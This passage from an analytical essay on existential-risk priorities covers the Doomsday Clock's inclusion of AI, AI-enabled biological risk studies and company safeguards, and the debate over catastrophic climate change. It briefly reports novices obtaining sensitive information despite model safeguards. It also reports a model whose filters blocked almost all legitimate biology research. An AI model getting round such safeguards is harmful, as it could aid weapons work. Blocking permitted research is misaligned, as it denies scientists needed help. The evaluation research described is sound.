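Earlier statements came closer to discussing extinction. The 2015 statement's only sentence on AI was about prominent people who doubted that humans would keep control of the technology. In 2020 the board worried about weapons that choose whom to kill without supervision. The Bulletin's *AI and other disruptive technologies to watch* (2024), published after GPT-4, discussed extinction most fully. The board reported that some respected experts feared existential risks from further rapid advances, but called the point "highly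 contested". Other experts thought such risks were very speculative and distracted from AI's immediate harms.

The board has thus treated AI mainly as a risk factor. Its chair, Daniel Holz of XLab, holds much the same view. Treating AI this way makes it easier for an organization focused on nuclear war to cover, because an article on AI in early-warning systems is also an article about nuclear war. Someone who accepts Ord's estimates would say that the Bulletin has added the less important part of the AI problem.

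### One clock for unlike dangers

Bronson wrote that including climate change remained one of the Bulletin's most controversial decisions and had confused some people. A nuclear exchange could wipe out civilization in minutes, while climate change causes damage over decades. According to the Associated Press, Richard Somerville, a climate scientist on the board, agreed in 2015 that the threat from climate change was not quite as all-or-nothing.

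The Clock's single setting also doesn't show which dangers changed. If nuclear danger fell and the danger from AI rose by the same amount, the setting would stay the same. News coverage can then emphasize whichever danger seems newest. The headline of Live Science's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks 4 seconds closer to midnight* (2026) gave "unregulated AI and 'mirror life'" as the reasons and left out nuclear war. But the Associated Press' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight over threats from nuclear weapons* (2026) listed nuclear weapons first, followed by climate change and AI. Two headlines are too few to show which emphasis is typical, but a comparison of headlines from before and after 2007 could.

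Adding dangers to the Clock may also make it harder to reward progress on nuclear weapons. In 1991, when the United States and the Soviet Union began deep cuts to their arsenals, the Bulletin moved the Clock back by seven minutes. A similar agreement today would leave climate change, engineered pathogens and AI untouched, so the board might move the Clock much less. It has moved the Clock back only once since 2007, by one minute in 2010, citing progress on arms control and climate. Worsening relations between the great powers could explain the lack of other backward moves equally well.

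The Bulletin's main answer is that the dangers interact. In 2007 its directors said that building nuclear power plants to reduce carbon emissions could spread the materials and technology for making bombs. In 2023 the board noted that the war in Ukraine had raised the risk of nuclear war and also led countries to invest in natural gas when they should have been cutting back on it.

Such links are a good reason for one organization to cover all the dangers, but not for combining them in one number. The board could publish a separate setting for each danger next to the overall one. Bronson argues that a single measure answers a simple question, whether humanity is at greater risk than in the past. That suits a symbol meant for the public, but a funder deciding between nuclear security and AI safety would learn almost nothing from the combined setting.

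### Why the Bulletin had room for AI

The Bulletin kept its nuclear specialists when it broadened its scope. Of the sixteen people who set the Clock in 2026, seven specialize in nuclear weapons or nuclear policy, three in climate and energy, two in biological threats, and one, Melanie Mitchell, in AI, judging by the biographies in the Bulletin's full statement. The others are Holz, an astrophysicist; former California governor Jerry Brown; and a retired Air Force general who writes about military technology. With only one AI researcher, the board is unlikely to let AI displace its other concerns, but it may struggle to judge the more technical arguments about losing control of AI.

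The magazine's staff are organized in a similar way. Sara Goudarzi edits its coverage of disruptive technologies, and her review of 2025 included articles on the AI revolution and the growing power of technology companies (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). Jessica McKenzie is the climate editor. In 2025 the Bulletin also began a year-long reporting series, "The AI Power Trip" (*A Thanksgiving message from the Bulletin of Atomic Scientists*, 2025).

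Flexible funding probably helped the Bulletin widen its coverage. The MacArthur Foundation gave it 22 grants worth $9.85 million between 1986 and 2021. The last came from the foundation's nuclear risk program, but the Bulletin could spend it on any part of its work. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2025) records another general support grant, for three years. Such funding lets editors take up AI or return to nuclear war without needing a donor's approval for the topic. By contrast, the ERA fellowship's second grant from Open Philanthropy was specifically for an AI program.

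The Bulletin's finances are modest, however. ProPublica's *Bulletin Of The Atomic Scientists* shows revenue of $2.21 million and expenses of $2.85 million in 2024. One year's deficit may mean little if the Bulletin recorded a multi-year grant in full when it first received it. If deficits of that size continued, they would use up its net assets in about four years. A large donor interested only in AI could then have much more influence. The Bulletin does not appear to publish how much it spends on each danger.

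The Bulletin added AI without giving up its older subjects, but this was easier for it than it would be for a research center. A website has no fixed number of pages, and outside experts can write for it without joining the staff. If a center with ten researchers and a fixed budget hires two AI specialists, it has to give up two other posts. To add AI and keep its older subjects, it would need new money for two more posts and enough unrestricted funding to replace its nuclear specialists when they leave.

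## Biosecurity programs and the turn to AI-enabled biological risk

Biosecurity programs could take up AI without leaving their own subject, because AI changes what people can do with biology. Most seem to have added AI to their older work rather than replacing it. The evidence that AI raises biological risk has grown since 2023, but it is uneven. AI models now answer practical virology questions much better than most virologists, yet in the largest laboratory trial, beginners with AI were no more likely to finish the work than those without it.

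AI-bio convergence means the ways AI increases or reduces biological risk. A chatbot might help someone make a known pathogen, and more specialized tools might help experts design a new one. The same tools might also speed up vaccine development or help doctors spot an outbreak sooner.

### Biosecurity before chatbots

Before 2023, biosecurity programs worked mainly on rules for dangerous research, DNA order screening, and pandemic preparedness. The debate over dangerous research intensified in 2011, when two teams announced that they had made a bird flu virus that could spread between mammals. The US government paused funding for some experiments of this kind in 2014 and replaced the pause with a special review in 2017. Critics of the experiments worried about laboratory accidents at least as much as about terrorism.

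Companies make DNA to order and ship it to laboratories. To screen an order, a company compares it with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. Several large suppliers agreed to do this in 2009, but screening remained largely voluntary. NTI, a Washington nonprofit founded in 2001 to reduce nuclear and biological threats, spent years working on common international screening standards. In 2024 it launched a separate organization to continue that work.

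The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which dates from 1998, was best known for its work on preparedness. It ran exercises in which officials responded to imaginary outbreaks, including one in 2001 about a smallpox attack and one in October 2019 about a new coronavirus. With NTI, it helped produce an index that ranked 195 countries by how well they could handle an epidemic. SecureBio, which grew out of MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt's work, promoted monitoring wastewater for unfamiliar pathogens. In London, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience advised the British government on extreme risks. Its 2021 report *Future Proof* made separate recommendations on biosecurity and AI.

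The case for this work did not depend on AI. Ord published his estimate of a 1 in 30 existential risk from engineered pandemics more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

### New work and new descriptions

A program has changed its work if it now runs projects that would make no sense without AI, but it has changed only how it describes that work if it cites AI as a new reason for projects it would have run anyway.

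SecureBio's work has changed. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that the organization's AI team tripled in 2025 and concentrated on testing whether models expand people's ability to do harm. Anthropic and OpenAI use SecureBio's virology questions to evaluate their models. New funding may have paid for the AI team's growth, so that growth doesn't show that SecureBio neglected wastewater monitoring.

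At Cambridge the change was small. In May 2025 CSER advertised for a researcher to study how AI might affect biosecurity, through deliberate misuse or by accident. The 12-month post depended on a donation for that subject. The researcher was also to examine why some advances had provoked more concern than others, and could conclude that people were exaggerating the danger from AI.

The Johns Hopkins center has at least added AI to its policy work. Its director, Tom Inglesby, and his colleague Anita Cicero co-wrote a 2024 comment in *Nature*, *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024). A short article takes little staff time, so it is weak evidence of how much the center's work has changed. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience already covered both AI and biological risk, and by late 2023 its researchers were writing about how AI might help people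 develop biological weapons.

NTI's *Risky Business* comments on the biological dangers of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which is a new kind of work for NTI. NTI's interest in DNA screening is much older, and AI mainly gives it another reason to pursue that work. AI could eventually change the work too, because it might help people design orders that screening misses. Anthropic tests its models for this ability. In September 2026, its newest model met all of the test's criteria for one of ten pathogens, but Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts that the results show whether a design would work.

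Coefficient Giving has put one executive in charge of its grants for both AI safety and biosecurity. In a 2026 update, the executive gave the urgency of AI as the main reason to move faster, described only grants for AI work, and mentioned biosecurity mainly as a rising budget. Yet the biosecurity budget has grown about as fast as the AI budget, and the biosecurity program still supports defenses unrelated to AI. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads the program, argued in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours for simple physical protection such as reusable respirators. So far, the joint leadership seems to have changed how Coefficient Giving explains its biosecurity grants more than what those grants support.

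### From planning exercises to virology tests

Two studies from early 2024 found little sign that chatbots helped. In the first, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) recruited 15 teams of three for the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, and had each team plan an attack in one of four scenarios. All the teams could use the internet, and two teams in each scenario also had a chatbot. RAND concluded that chatbots did not increase the risk of an attack. Walsh (2024) objected in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that this conclusion may be overstated, since the study covered only planning. With eight chatbot teams, the study could also easily have missed a moderate effect.

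OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. All of them could use the internet, and a random half of each group could also use GPT-4. On a 10-point scale for accuracy, the experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher, according to OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). Neither difference was statistically significant. The experts' version of GPT-4 did not refuse dangerous questions, which may explain part of their larger gain. Like RAND, OpenAI tested only what people could find out and write down. Today's models are also far more capable than GPT-4.

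In 2025 SecureBio and its partners published the Virology Capabilities Test, a test of practical problem-solving in the virology laboratory. Each question has several statements, and test-takers get credit only if they select every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing on a question with four statements would succeed one time in 16. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties. The best model at the time outscored 94 percent of them.

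Scores have since risen to more than twice the experts' average. GPT-6 Astra scored 56 percent in September 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58 percent, about the same as its predecessor. But the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the test as measuring knowledge relevant to the risk, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

A model's knowledge is dangerous only if people can use it. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 people with little biology experience difficult problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. About 90 percent of participants reported little trouble getting sensitive information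 from the models despite the safeguards.

The models often did better alone than when novices used them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that participants did not make full use of the models. The benefit could therefore grow if people get better at using AI, even if the models do not improve.

### The laboratory trial

The best evidence about physical laboratory work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 novices had eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus. They worked alone, without instructions or help from staff. Half, chosen at random, could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety filters turned off, while the others had only the internet.

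Three of the tasks formed the core of the process. Before the results were known, specialists and superforecasters predicted how many people would complete all three.

| | With AI | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed all three core tasks, forecast | 27% | 12% |
| Completed all three core tasks, actual | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, actual | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate. Instead, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, compared with five of the 76 without it. AI seemed to help people grow cells, although the difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Combining the results for all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74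 to 2.62.

This is partly because laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. The models also made mistakes, and novices may not have known enough to notice them. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

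The trial does not show that AI is harmless. So few people succeeded that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. The models tested are also more than a year old. On the other hand, the participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project, so even those who succeeded were far from being able to make a weapon. The results are a good reason to doubt forecasts based only on how much biology a model knows.

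### What the AI companies decided

AI companies tightened safeguards before they had proof that their models could help people make biological weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on stricter safeguards because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. In July, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks. According to OpenAI's publication *ChatGPT agent*, the company did so without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice.

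Both companies use a lower threshold for models that could help someone with little training make a known weapon, and a higher one for models that could help create new threats. In September 2026, both treated their newest models as falling between the two thresholds.

The evidence for these decisions is weaker than the thresholds suggest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests for the lower threshold, and the model passed three. On one of these it scored 63 percent, below the 80 percent that OpenAI takes as a warning sign, and passed only because OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90 percent. This precaution is sensible because a model that refuses may know the answer, but it also means that training a model to refuse more often can make it look more dangerous. OpenAI says further laboratory trials might change its conclusion.

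Anthropic relies more on expert opinion. According to its *System Card* (2026), biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2 out of 4 for how much it helped them, meaning it saved them meaningful time. None rated it equal to a world-leading specialist. They found it had few original ideas and made mistakes that only a knowledgeable person would catch.

AI did better in an exercise on defending a crop against an engineered disease. Five biologists each worked with someone skilled at using AI, and the graders could not reliably tell the plant-disease specialists' plans from the other biologists'. So AI may already make up for some missing expertise, at least in written plans.

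Models may soon reach the higher threshold. In June 2026 Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below it but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that Mythos 5.1, the September model, probably falls below the threshold. However, it criticizes Anthropic for relying on possibly fewer than ten experts and for not asking anyone outside the company to check its conclusion.

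The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for 11 months Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not cover the platforms where contractors rated its models. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms.

There is now some evidence of attempted misuse outside experiments. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases of biological research that might have contributed to weapons, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, saw the work of "state-sponsored biological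 weapons developers" in them.

If Weber is right, the most urgent danger may come from trained scientists rather than novices. That would fit the other evidence, since experts can recognize a model's mistakes and already have the laboratory skills the novices lacked. Some of the older work would also become more valuable, because a government with its own weapons program might use a model without safeguards, and then treaties, intelligence and defenses against disease would matter more than a chatbot's filters.

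### What the focus on AI adds and what it may push aside

The focus on AI has brought biosecurity programs new money and access. CSER's post is one example. Another is the laboratory trial, whose funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group set up by AI companies. Running the trial with the safety filters off presumably required the companies' cooperation. Companies now consider SecureBio's test results, among other evidence, before they release a model, which gives biosecurity specialists an influence over AI that few of them had in 2022.

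This closeness could also bias the field. An organization that sells or designs tests for AI risk has a reason to think the risk is serious, while an AI company has a reason to favor reassuring results. But the laboratory trial did not show the large effect some people expected, and its organizers still published it. They also say the funders had no authority over how they designed or ran it.

Urgency about AI can attract funding for defenses that work against any disease. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* sets out a five-part plan that includes faster development of medical treatments, earlier warning of outbreaks, and better diagnosis and preparedness, all of which would help in a natural pandemic. None of the five headings mentions protective equipment or clean air, although preparedness could cover both.

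The main worry is that biosecurity programs will come to favor measures that work only against AI-enabled threats. A chatbot filter does nothing about a virus that jumps from animals to people or escapes from a laboratory, while good masks, ventilation and air filters reduce the spread of any airborne disease. Suppose better safeguards on AI models would prevent half of all deaths from AI-enabled attacks, and cleaner air, for the same cost, would prevent a fifth of deaths from every kind of pandemic. The safeguards would be the better choice only if AI-enabled attacks caused more than 40 percent of expected pandemic deaths.

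Nobody knows the true share, and it depends partly on which catastrophes one counts. Ord put the existential risk from natural pandemics at only 1 in 10,000, about 300 times lower than the risk from engineered ones. Someone who accepts his figures would worry little about neglecting natural disease, but someone trying to prevent any pandemic that kills millions would worry much more, since many of those have been natural. Both could still support clean air, because it would slow natural pathogens as well as those designed with AI. They would disagree mainly about how much to spend on testing and restricting AI models.

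Restrictions on AI can also hinder defense. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. After an update in August, the system passed about 85 percent fewer biology questions to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). But the company acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development, because research on a treatment can look much like research on a weapon. Vetted scientists can apply for access to models with looser restrictions, but if the vetting is slow, the safeguards could delay vaccine development.

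Biosecurity may also become a lower priority in a program that covers AI as well. The New York Times notes that biological misuse has received less attention as an existential risk of AI than cyberattacks or systems that don't follow human intentions. An executive who runs both programs has good reason to look for projects that serve both. Laboratory safety and masks are easier to overlook when the organization focuses mainly on preparing for transformative AI.

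### Mirror life as a test

Mirror life, the mirror-image organisms that the *Bulletin*'s board warned about in 2026, can help show whether a focus on AI makes people miss other biological dangers. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defenses of people, animals and plants. They thought creating such bacteria was probably at least a decade away and recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed it would be safe. Some of them had worked toward creating mirror life themselves. AI was not central to the warning. The danger would come from scientists pursuing an ambitious project in synthetic biology, and chatbot filters would do little to prevent it.

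The leaders of the biosecurity programs that took up AI were aware of it. Esvelt, Inglesby and Jaspreet Pannu, who was first author on the *Nature* comment on AI, were all among the 38.

80,000 Hours also covered mirror life while it was shifting its focus to AGI. A staff member explained that the risk seemed especially pressing. But when 80,000 Hours announced its new strategy, it cited this coverage as an example of a difficult decision about what to publish on subjects not directly related to AI. It might not have covered a less dramatic biological danger unconnected to AI.

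This is encouraging, but mirror life is an easy test for people who study existential risk. It is new, few people were working on it, and it could conceivably threaten most complex life, all of which attract the field's attention whether or not AI is involved. An ordinary laboratory accident or a natural influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people has none of these features. A harder test would be whether funders have kept paying for laboratory safety and pandemic preparedness since 2023, especially now that the United States has cut its public health programs.

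## The dispute over catastrophic climate change

Work on climate change has billions of dollars a year from donors, millions of committed supporters and a UN panel that regularly reviews the science. Nuclear security and biosecurity mostly lack such support. This is one reason many existential-risk researchers rank climate change far below AI. They also think it is very unlikely to kill everyone, and that the world is heading for less warming than people once feared. Their critics, several of them at CSER, reply that scientists have neglected the worst cases and that climate change could bring down civilization indirectly, through hunger, war and failing institutions.

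The two sides disagree more about what counts as a catastrophe and how to respond to unquantifiable dangers than about the climate itself.

### Less warming than people feared

Ord divides the problem into how much carbon people emit, how much warming that causes, and how much damage the warming does. The news on the first two has been fairly good. Many of the direst predictions assume the highest of the four original emissions pathways, known as RCP 8.5, but the world is on course for somewhere between the two lowest.

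The second step depends on climate sensitivity, which is roughly how much the world would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. The doubling alone would cause about 1.2°C of warming, but feedbacks from water vapor and clouds add an uncertain amount. For 40 years, scientists put the likely range at 1.5°C to 4.5°C, with about a 1 in 6 chance that it was higher. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has since narrowed the range to 2.5°C to 4°C, and considers it 95 percent likely that climate sensitivity is below 5°C.

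These two uncertainties multiply, because each doubling of carbon dioxide adds about the same amount of warming. If carbon dioxide doubled and the sensitivity were 3°C, the world would eventually warm by 3°C. If carbon dioxide quadrupled and the sensitivity were 5°C, it would warm by 10°C. Ruling out the top of both ranges therefore removes most of the extreme outcomes, where Ord saw much of the existential risk.

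The fullest version of this case is a 2022 report by John Halstead, written as research for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Halstead put the most likely warming under the policies of the time at about 2.7°C. He gave 4°C about a 5 percent chance and 6°C well under 1 percent, although earlier estimates had put 6°C above 10 percent. The outlook has hardly changed since. In late 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, and 2.3°C to 2.5°C if countries kept their pledges.

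Halstead also considered what would happen if people burned all the fossil fuel they could recover. The most likely result would be 7°C of warming, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C. That would be a disaster, but he argues that it could not set off a runaway greenhouse effect that made the planet uninhabitable. Models suggest that a runaway would require at least 3,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with 415 when he wrote, and there isn't enough recoverable fuel to reach that level. The Earth has been 17°C hotter than today without losing all its life, though this is weaker evidence that people who depend on farming would survive.

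In all of Halstead's models, the risk of extinction from the direct effects of climate change was at most 1 in 100,000. His best guess for the indirect risk of existential catastrophe was also about 1 in 100,000, and he struggled to get it above 1 in 1,000. Ord estimated the risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000, so their estimates differ by a factor of about 50, though both rank the risk low.

Economic models suggest that most people will be richer in 2100 than today despite warming. Models that add up the damage in each sector put the loss from 4°C of warming at about 5 percent of the world's output, while models that estimate the effect on the whole economy at once put it at up to about 25 percent. If income per person would otherwise triple by 2100, even a 25 percent loss would leave it at 2.25 times today's level. But the sector models leave out tipping points and wars, and a global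 average can hide severe losses in poor, hot countries, which Halstead expects to suffer most.

### The case for studying the worst cases

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) called for a research program on catastrophic climate change. It defines extreme climate change as warming of 3°C or more by 2100. Even Halstead's figures imply about a 35 percent chance of warming that high, assuming a bell curve centered on 2.7°C with a 5 percent chance of 4°C or more.

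Kemp and colleagues see four ways in which warming could contribute to a global collapse:

- It could push societies beyond what they can adapt to, as regional climate changes may have done to some earlier civilizations.
- It could set off other catastrophes, such as a war or an epidemic.
- Shortages of food, water and land could combine with economic losses until many systems fail at once.
- It could prevent people from recovering from a different disaster, such as a nuclear war.

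The 2022 paper "Climate Endgame" lists famine, extreme weather, conflict and diseases carried by insects and other animals as the likely main killers. In the four top maize-producing regions, the yearly chance of losing more than 10 percent of production rises from 7 percent at 2°C of warming to 86 percent at 4°C. About 30 million people now live where the average annual temperature exceeds 29°C. By around 2070, 2 billion could, many of them in countries that are already politically unstable.

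The second projection assumes fairly high emissions and rapid population growth, so it probably overstates the danger. The historical argument is also weak on its own, because past societies could not import food when their harvests failed. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons require care, and add that trade networks create their own weaknesses.

They are more worried than Ord about climate sensitivity, and cite an 18 percent chance that it exceeds 4.5°C. That is hard to reconcile with the IPCC's 95 percent confidence that it is below 5°C, since there would then have to be at least a 13 percent chance that it is between 4.5°C and 5°C.

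Clouds are another point of disagreement. Some simulations suggest that at very high levels of carbon dioxide, a type of low cloud that cools the planet could break up, adding about 8°C of warming. Kemp and colleagues write that the world could approach that level by the end of the century. Halstead puts it at 1,200 parts per million, almost three times the 2022 level, and finds it hard to think of a plausible way to reach it. His argument is weaker if people have less control over how much carbon dioxide enters the atmosphere because thawing permafrost and burning forests release much more than models project.

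### Food, conflict and failing institutions

SJ Beard and six colleagues, most of them at CSER, had set out a framework for the indirect routes in 2021. They argued that humans are very adaptable, so a change threatens a global catastrophe only if it is too large or too fast to adapt to, requires more coordination than people can manage, or undermines their efforts to adapt. Climate change is probably too mild and too slow to meet the conditions on size and speed, but it might meet the other two. For example, a country short of food might ban exports, raising prices elsewhere and leading other countries to ban exports too. They also worried about a "death spiral" in which damaged ecosystems weaken societies, which then do more damage to ecosystems.

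When they posted the article online, Halstead objected that it exaggerated the threat to food. Studies typically find that 5°C of warming would reduce yields of major crops by up to 20 percent, while better farming should raise yields by 25 to 150 percent by 2050. If better farming raised yields by only 25 percent, a 20 percent loss would cancel the gain (1.25 × 0.8 = 1), and a growing population would have less food per person. At the middle of the range, yields would still rise by half. Warming would also not reach 5°C by 2050, if it ever did.

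Halstead's objection makes a long-term global food shortage look unlikely, but it does less to rule out a sudden shortage, the kind that concerned Beard and colleagues. A world that grows 50 percent more food can still face a famine if several major harvests fail in the same year and governments stop exporting.

In *Re-framing the threat of global warming*, Richards, Lupton and Allwood (2021) searched about 3,000 publications for studies that used data from 1990 onward to connect climate change, food shortages and collapse. No modern global society has collapsed, so they used three stand-ins for collapse: deaths from starvation, deaths in conflict, and emigration. They combined the 41 studies they found into a diagram of causes and effects, with thicker lines for links that more studies had examined.

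Researchers have evidence for many of the individual steps in the diagram, but a thick line means that a link is well studied, not that it is strong. A drought that drives thousands of farmers abroad is also far less severe than the end of a civilization. Richards and colleagues knew of no study that had tested how climate change might lead all the way to the collapse of a modern society.

War is probably the most important indirect route. Halstead noted that most research concerns civil wars, in which poverty and weak governments have so far mattered much more than the climate. He found it difficult to see how warming could cause a war between the United States and either China or Russia, but easier to imagine it adding to tension between India and Pakistan or between India and China. He concluded that anyone worried about such wars would do better to work directly on relations between these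 countries.

### Is high warming under-studied?

Kemp and colleagues support their claim of neglect with two studies led by Florian Jehn, the first of which Kemp co-wrote. The studies used software to search IPCC reports for mentions of different temperatures. They found that warming of at least 3°C gets less coverage than its likelihood would justify, and that newer reports have shifted toward 2°C and below. There is a similar gap in health research, where only 9 percent of 2,143 papers on health and climate change had a dedicated discussion of extreme effects or of systemic risks such as famine and conflict.

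In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (October 2022), Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie agreed that researchers should study catastrophe but argued that the literature already gave extreme cases too much attention. The highest emissions scenarios, now widely considered implausible, account for about half of the scenario mentions in recent IPCC reports on climate impacts.

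Both counts can be right, because a study can use an extreme emissions scenario without examining extreme warming. For example, it might use the highest scenario to predict crop losses in 2050, when the world would have warmed by only about 2°C. It would count as research on an extreme scenario but would not cover a world that is 4°C warmer. In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues add that running a high-emissions scenario is not the same as assessing extreme risks, which also depend on how societies respond.

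For a center studying catastrophes, the count of temperatures is therefore more relevant. But the size of the gap it shows depends on how likely high warming is. If 4°C has only a 5 percent chance, scientists could reasonably write much less about it than when it looked like the probable outcome. Each side also relied partly on its own earlier research.

In *Connecting disciplines and decades*, the disaster researcher Ilan Kelman (2022) welcomed the call for research in *Climate Endgame* but pointed out that scholars have studied rare, severe disasters for decades, and criticized the paper for using ideas such as tipping points uncritically. In *Reply to Kelman*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) accepted that the subject has a long history but said that few earlier works considered human extinction. They also defended the research on tipping points.

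### Whether the research could do harm

Burgess and colleagues warned that governments can use fear of catastrophe to justify terrible policies. They noted that predictions of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilization in several countries and to China's one-child policy. They also cited Sri Lanka's sudden ban on synthetic fertilizer in 2021, which contributed to a farming crisis. The overpopulation example is more relevant, since Sri Lanka's government was worried about pollution, not the end of civilization. Kemp and colleagues answered that research on extreme risks can also help, as when models of nuclear winter in the 1980s strengthened the movement for disarmament.

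A second worry is that people will give up. In *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022) feared that the research agenda could make climate change look unsolvable. They preferred projects in communities of roughly 10,000 to a million people, small enough for trust and large enough to make a difference. In *Reply to Bhowmik et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) found no strong evidence that discussing extreme risks makes people fatalistic. Studies comparing hopeful and frightening messages have mixed results, and one found that worry was the best predictor of support for climate action.

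The last exchange was about who should do the work. *Climate Endgame* proposed an IPCC special report, since none of the panel's 14 special reports had covered catastrophic climate change. The legal scholars J. B. Ruhl and Robin Craig suggested an independent government agency. In *Reply to Ruhl and Craig* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues conceded that the IPCC is slow and that its need for consensus tends to weaken its conclusions, but thought an agency tied to one country would have less international legitimacy. They also opposed planning drastic measures, such as forced relocation, without democratic consent.

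### When indirect harm changes the ranking

Whether the indirect routes matter for priorities depends on what one compares climate change with. Ord guessed that great-power war contributes about 1 in 60, or 1.67 percentage points, to existential risk. The table shows the effect of assuming that climate change is responsible for part of that contribution, and that Ord's 1 in 1,000 covers only the other risks from climate change.

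| Share of the great-power war risk due to climate change | Total risk from climate change | Compared with nuclear war (0.1%) | Compared with AI (10%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1% | Equal | Much lower |
| A tenth | 0.27% | Higher | Much lower |
| All of it | 1.77% | Higher | Lower |

Ord's figures give climate change and nuclear war the same existential risk. If climate change also accounts for just a tenth of the danger from great-power war, its total contribution rises well above that of nuclear war. But even if it caused every such war, it would still contribute less than a fifth as much existential risk as AI. Someone who accepts Ord's figures can therefore agree with much of what Kemp and Beard say about indirect harm and still prioritize AI.

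The comparison with nuclear war is also somewhat unfair, because nuclear weapons have indirect effects too. Halstead says the same of all the other risks, and expects that the hazards with the largest direct risks will usually have the largest indirect ones. By his figures, climate change indirectly contributes about 0.001 percentage points of risk, too little to change any of the rankings in the table.

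The ranking of AI above climate change is less secure for lesser catastrophes. The Persuasion Tournament's superforecasters gave AI a 2.13 percent chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, and nuclear weapons 4 percent. If climate change caused a tenth of the nuclear risk, it would account for 0.4 percentage points. It would then outrank AI if it also had more than about a 1.7 percent chance of killing a tenth of humanity in other ways. Neither side has established that chance, but 1.7 percent is not an absurd estimate for a century of famine, heat and disease.

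The two sides often address different questions. Ord and Halstead mainly ask whether climate change could permanently ruin humanity's future. *Climate Endgame* uses thresholds of 10 and 25 percent population loss, and describes both as partly arbitrary. Kemp (2023) argues that "Is climate change an existential threat?" is not a sensible question, and that existing definitions of "existential" are no use for assessing catastrophic risk. But a funder choosing between AI and climate change still has to decide whether extinction is much worse than a collapse from which people recover.

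### Money for the climate and money for the worst cases

Halstead argued for other priorities largely on the grounds that they were more neglected than climate change. He estimated that philanthropists were spending about $10 billion a year on climate change, and society as a whole about $1 trillion. A later estimate by the ClimateWorks Foundation put philanthropy for reducing emissions at $9 billion to $16 billion in 2023. Halstead thought an extra dollar would do more good if spent on reducing the risks from AI, engineered pathogens or nuclear war, but he did not want to cut existing climate spending and had helped set up a climate fund at Founders Pledge.

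The funding gap between climate change and AI has narrowed since then. AI safety funders were expected to spend $1.8 billion in 2026, which is 18 percent of Halstead's figure for climate philanthropy, so his argument from neglect now applies much more clearly to nuclear war and biosecurity than to AI.

Defenders of climate research can reply that very little of the $10 billion in climate philanthropy pays for research on collapse. Nobody seems to have added up the amount. If it were $10 million a year, another $10 million would double that funding while increasing the total by only 0.1 percent.

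However, ordinary climate spending also makes the worst cases less likely. On the bell curve used earlier, reducing expected warming from 2.7°C to 2.4°C would cut the chance of reaching 4°C from about 5 percent to about 2 percent. So the total budget is good evidence that preventing extreme warming is not neglected. It is much weaker evidence that anyone is working out how to keep people fed and governments functioning if prevention fails.

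Climate change is the second-largest theme in the existential-risk literature, close behind AI. Jehn and colleagues found that papers on climate change share especially many references with the field's founding texts. Beard and Kemp (2024), in *Existential Change*, call climate change one of the most empirically well-studied risks. This does not show that anyone has studied collapse in depth, but it does mean that the claim of neglect holds only for particular questions, such as how harvest failures might spread into wars.

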